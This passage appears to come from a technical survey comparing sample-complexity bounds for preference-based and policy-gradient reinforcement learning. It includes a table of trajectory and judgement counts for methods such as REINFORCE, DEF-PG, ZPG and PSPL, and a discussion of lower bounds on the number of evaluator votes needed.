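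For a fixed set of earlier labels, the simple regret after $K$ episodes is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3}{K}},$$

up to logarithms. A regret of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ votes and twice as many trajectories. With 10 states, 4 actions and 80 steps, and a permitted regret of 5% of the largest possible return, this comes to about 13 million votes before constants. The theorem averages over the starting distributions, so it covers typical problems and not the worst one. It also contains no counterpart of $L$, the factor that in other bounds reflects how little lopsided votes reveal.

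The theorem's regret bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of earlier labels, which can't hold in general because the paper makes no assumption about the policy that produced the earlier trajectories. If they never include the best action in some state, no number of labels on them can show how good that action is. Yet with 1,000 labels from a nearly perfect evaluator, the formula multiplies the quantity under the square root by about $e^{-249}$, so a single new episode would be enough.

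Agnihotri and colleagues tested an approximate version that replaces the exact distributions with repeated fits to randomly reweighted data. On two small simulated control tasks, with five runs each, it had lower regret than two earlier preference-based algorithms. Regret fell further when there were more earlier labels or when those labels came from a better-informed evaluator.

### The upper bounds side by side

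The totals in the table omit constants, logarithms and powers of $L$. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* gives the totals for REINFORCE (the basic policy gradient method) and DEF-PG (a version that reuses trajectories). The totals for Zhang and Ying's ZPG algorithm follow from setting each term of their bound equal to $\varepsilon$.

| Method and setting | Feedback | Guarantee | Trajectories | Judgements | Key assumptions |
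|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, discounted | Visible rewards | Gradient length at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | none | Smooth value function, bounded noise |
| DEF-PG, discounted | Visible rewards | Gradient length at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | none | As above, and $\nabla\log\pi$ bounded and continuous |
| ZPG (Zhang and Ying), fixed length | Panels compare pairs | Squared gradient length at most $\varepsilon$ | $H^3d^4\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $H^3d^8\varepsilon^{-5}$ | Known link, smooth value function |
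| Advantage-based (Liu and colleagues), discounted | Panels compare pairs and judge single trajectories | Average shortfall and average violation at most $\varepsilon$ | $N\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $N\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Simulator can start anywhere, some policy is safe with a margin |
| Zeroth-order (Liu and colleagues), discounted | As above | As above | $Nd^4\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $Nd^{10}\varepsilon^{-8}$ | Policy can represent any action probabilities, some policy is safe with a margin |
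| ZO-LBPG (Chen and colleagues), discounted | As above | Every policy safe, final shortfall of order $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}+d^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ | Safe starting policy, shared seeds, known smoothness |
| Planned labelling (Zhan and colleagues), fixed length | One vote per pair | Shortfall at most $\varepsilon$ | $(\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert k+k^2)\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $k^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Linear reward with known features |
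| BSAD (Zhang, Wei and Ying), fixed length | One answer per pair of batches of size $K$ | Best policy | $H^3K\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^3/(\Delta q)^2$ | $H^3\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^3/(\Delta q)^2$ | Error-free evaluators, every state reachable |
| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues), single step | One vote per pair | Parameter error at most $\varepsilon$ | $C(R)+R^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $C(R)+R^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Linear policy class that contains the target |
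| PSPL (Agnihotri and colleagues), fixed length | One vote per pair | Average regret over the prior at most $\varepsilon$ | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert H^3\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert H^3\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Correct prior, known reward features |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. For a gradient length of $\varepsilon$, ZPG needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$ trajectories and $\varepsilon^{-10}$ judgements, while REINFORCE needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories. ZPG appears to need fewer trajectories in the table only because its $\varepsilon$ there bounds the squared length of the gradient.

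Changing the exponent can't convert a guarantee on the gradient into one on the shortfall. One algorithm that *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* cites reaches a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ trajectories but needs $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ to make the gradient as small as $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee for ZO-LBPG is much stronger than those in the neighbouring rows, since the algorithms of Liu and colleagues may run unsafe policies during training. On-policy DPO approaches a regularised target in a single-step problem. BSAD's total depends on $\Delta$, the margin by which the best action wins comparisons, rather than on $\varepsilon$.

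The two algorithms of Liu and colleagues solve the same problem, and the advantage-based one has the better rate in $\varepsilon$ for both totals. Planned labelling and PSPL both have the rate $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and use one vote per pair. They fit a single reward function to all the votes, so neither needs a large panel for each pair.

### What no method can avoid

Suppose each of two policies always earns the same return, and the two returns differ by 0.1. Evaluators comparing their trajectories will prefer the better policy's 52.5% of the time, so identifying that policy with 95% confidence takes about 1,080 judgements. Halving the difference quadruples that number. Any method that learns from such judgements therefore needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ of them. Making a separate choice of this kind in each of the running example's ten states would take about 11,000 judgements.

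The best direct-route total for the running example, 44 million, has the same exponent but is 4,000 times as large. Part of the difference is real, because returns in that calculation vary from run to run, and part comes from worst-case bounds. The published rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ per state–action pair is a factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ above this floor, entirely because of the panels.

The upper bounds also grow exponentially with the range of returns, through $L$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's lower bound for reward models doesn't contain $L$, but some problems do require exponentially many votes, as this example shows. Suppose a risky action succeeds in 10% of runs and otherwise earns nothing. A success earns either 9 or 11, and the designer doesn't know which. A safe action always earns 1. The risky action averages either 0.9 or 1.1, so the right choice depends on whether a success earns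 9 or 11.

Only comparisons between a success and something else can reveal this. The most informative comparison is between a success and the safe action, where the difference is 8 or 10. About one evaluator in 3,000 prefers the safe action if the difference is 8, and one in 22,000 if it is 10. Distinguishing these two cases with 95% confidence takes about 24,000 votes. Halving all the rewards reduces this to about 1,000 votes, and doubling them raises it to 27 million. Adding trajectories with intermediate returns would avoid this growth, because evaluators could then compare outcomes of similar quality.

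For policy gradient methods with visible rewards, *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* proves lower bounds on the number of queries needed to reach a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$. The bound is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ if each query returns feedback on one policy, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ if a query can return feedback on two policies that share the same randomness. REINFORCE and DEF-PG achieve these rates.

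REINFORCE makes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates and needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories for each. DEF-PG keeps a running estimate of the gradient and, for most updates, uses one trajectory to estimate only how the gradient changed since the last policy. When the two policies are close, this estimate has little noise. Occasionally the algorithm re-estimates the whole gradient from a large batch, so that errors don't accumulate. It uses about two trajectories per update on average, but it needs shorter steps, so it makes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates.

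DEF-PG uses each trajectory to evaluate both policies, reweighting it according to how likely each policy was to produce it. Earlier methods drew every trajectory from one policy, and their weights can have infinite variance. For a policy with normally distributed actions, this happens once one standard deviation is $\sqrt2$ times the other. DEF-PG draws half its trajectories from each policy, which keeps every weight below 2. The same reweighting should work for judged pairs, because the weights depend only on the policies' action probabilities. One panel's votes could then be used for two successive updates, though reusing the votes would not reduce their bias.

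The lower bounds are proved only for a black-box model, where the learner chooses policy parameters and sees the rewards and the vectors $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, but not the states or actions. The rewards in this model may also depend directly on the policy's parameters. The proof relies on this dependence, because it takes a hard problem from general optimisation and uses its objective function as the reward. In an ordinary Markov decision process, rewards depend only on states and actions, and a learner who sees the states and actions may need fewer samples. In the running example, it could estimate the 10-state transition table and compute the gradient from it. The paper leaves open whether the same rates hold in the ordinary setting.

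Within the black-box model, the lower bounds on trajectories should also apply to learners who receive votes, because anyone who sees the returns can simulate Bradley–Terry evaluators with a random number generator. If so, a method such as ZPG, which runs the two policies independently, needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories, compared with its proven rate of $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The comparison is only suggestive, because ZPG's theorem assumes bounded returns and the hard problems used for the lower bounds have normally distributed rewards. The argument also gives no separate lower bound on judgements, so we can't tell from it how many of ZPG's $\varepsilon^{-10}$ judgements are necessary.
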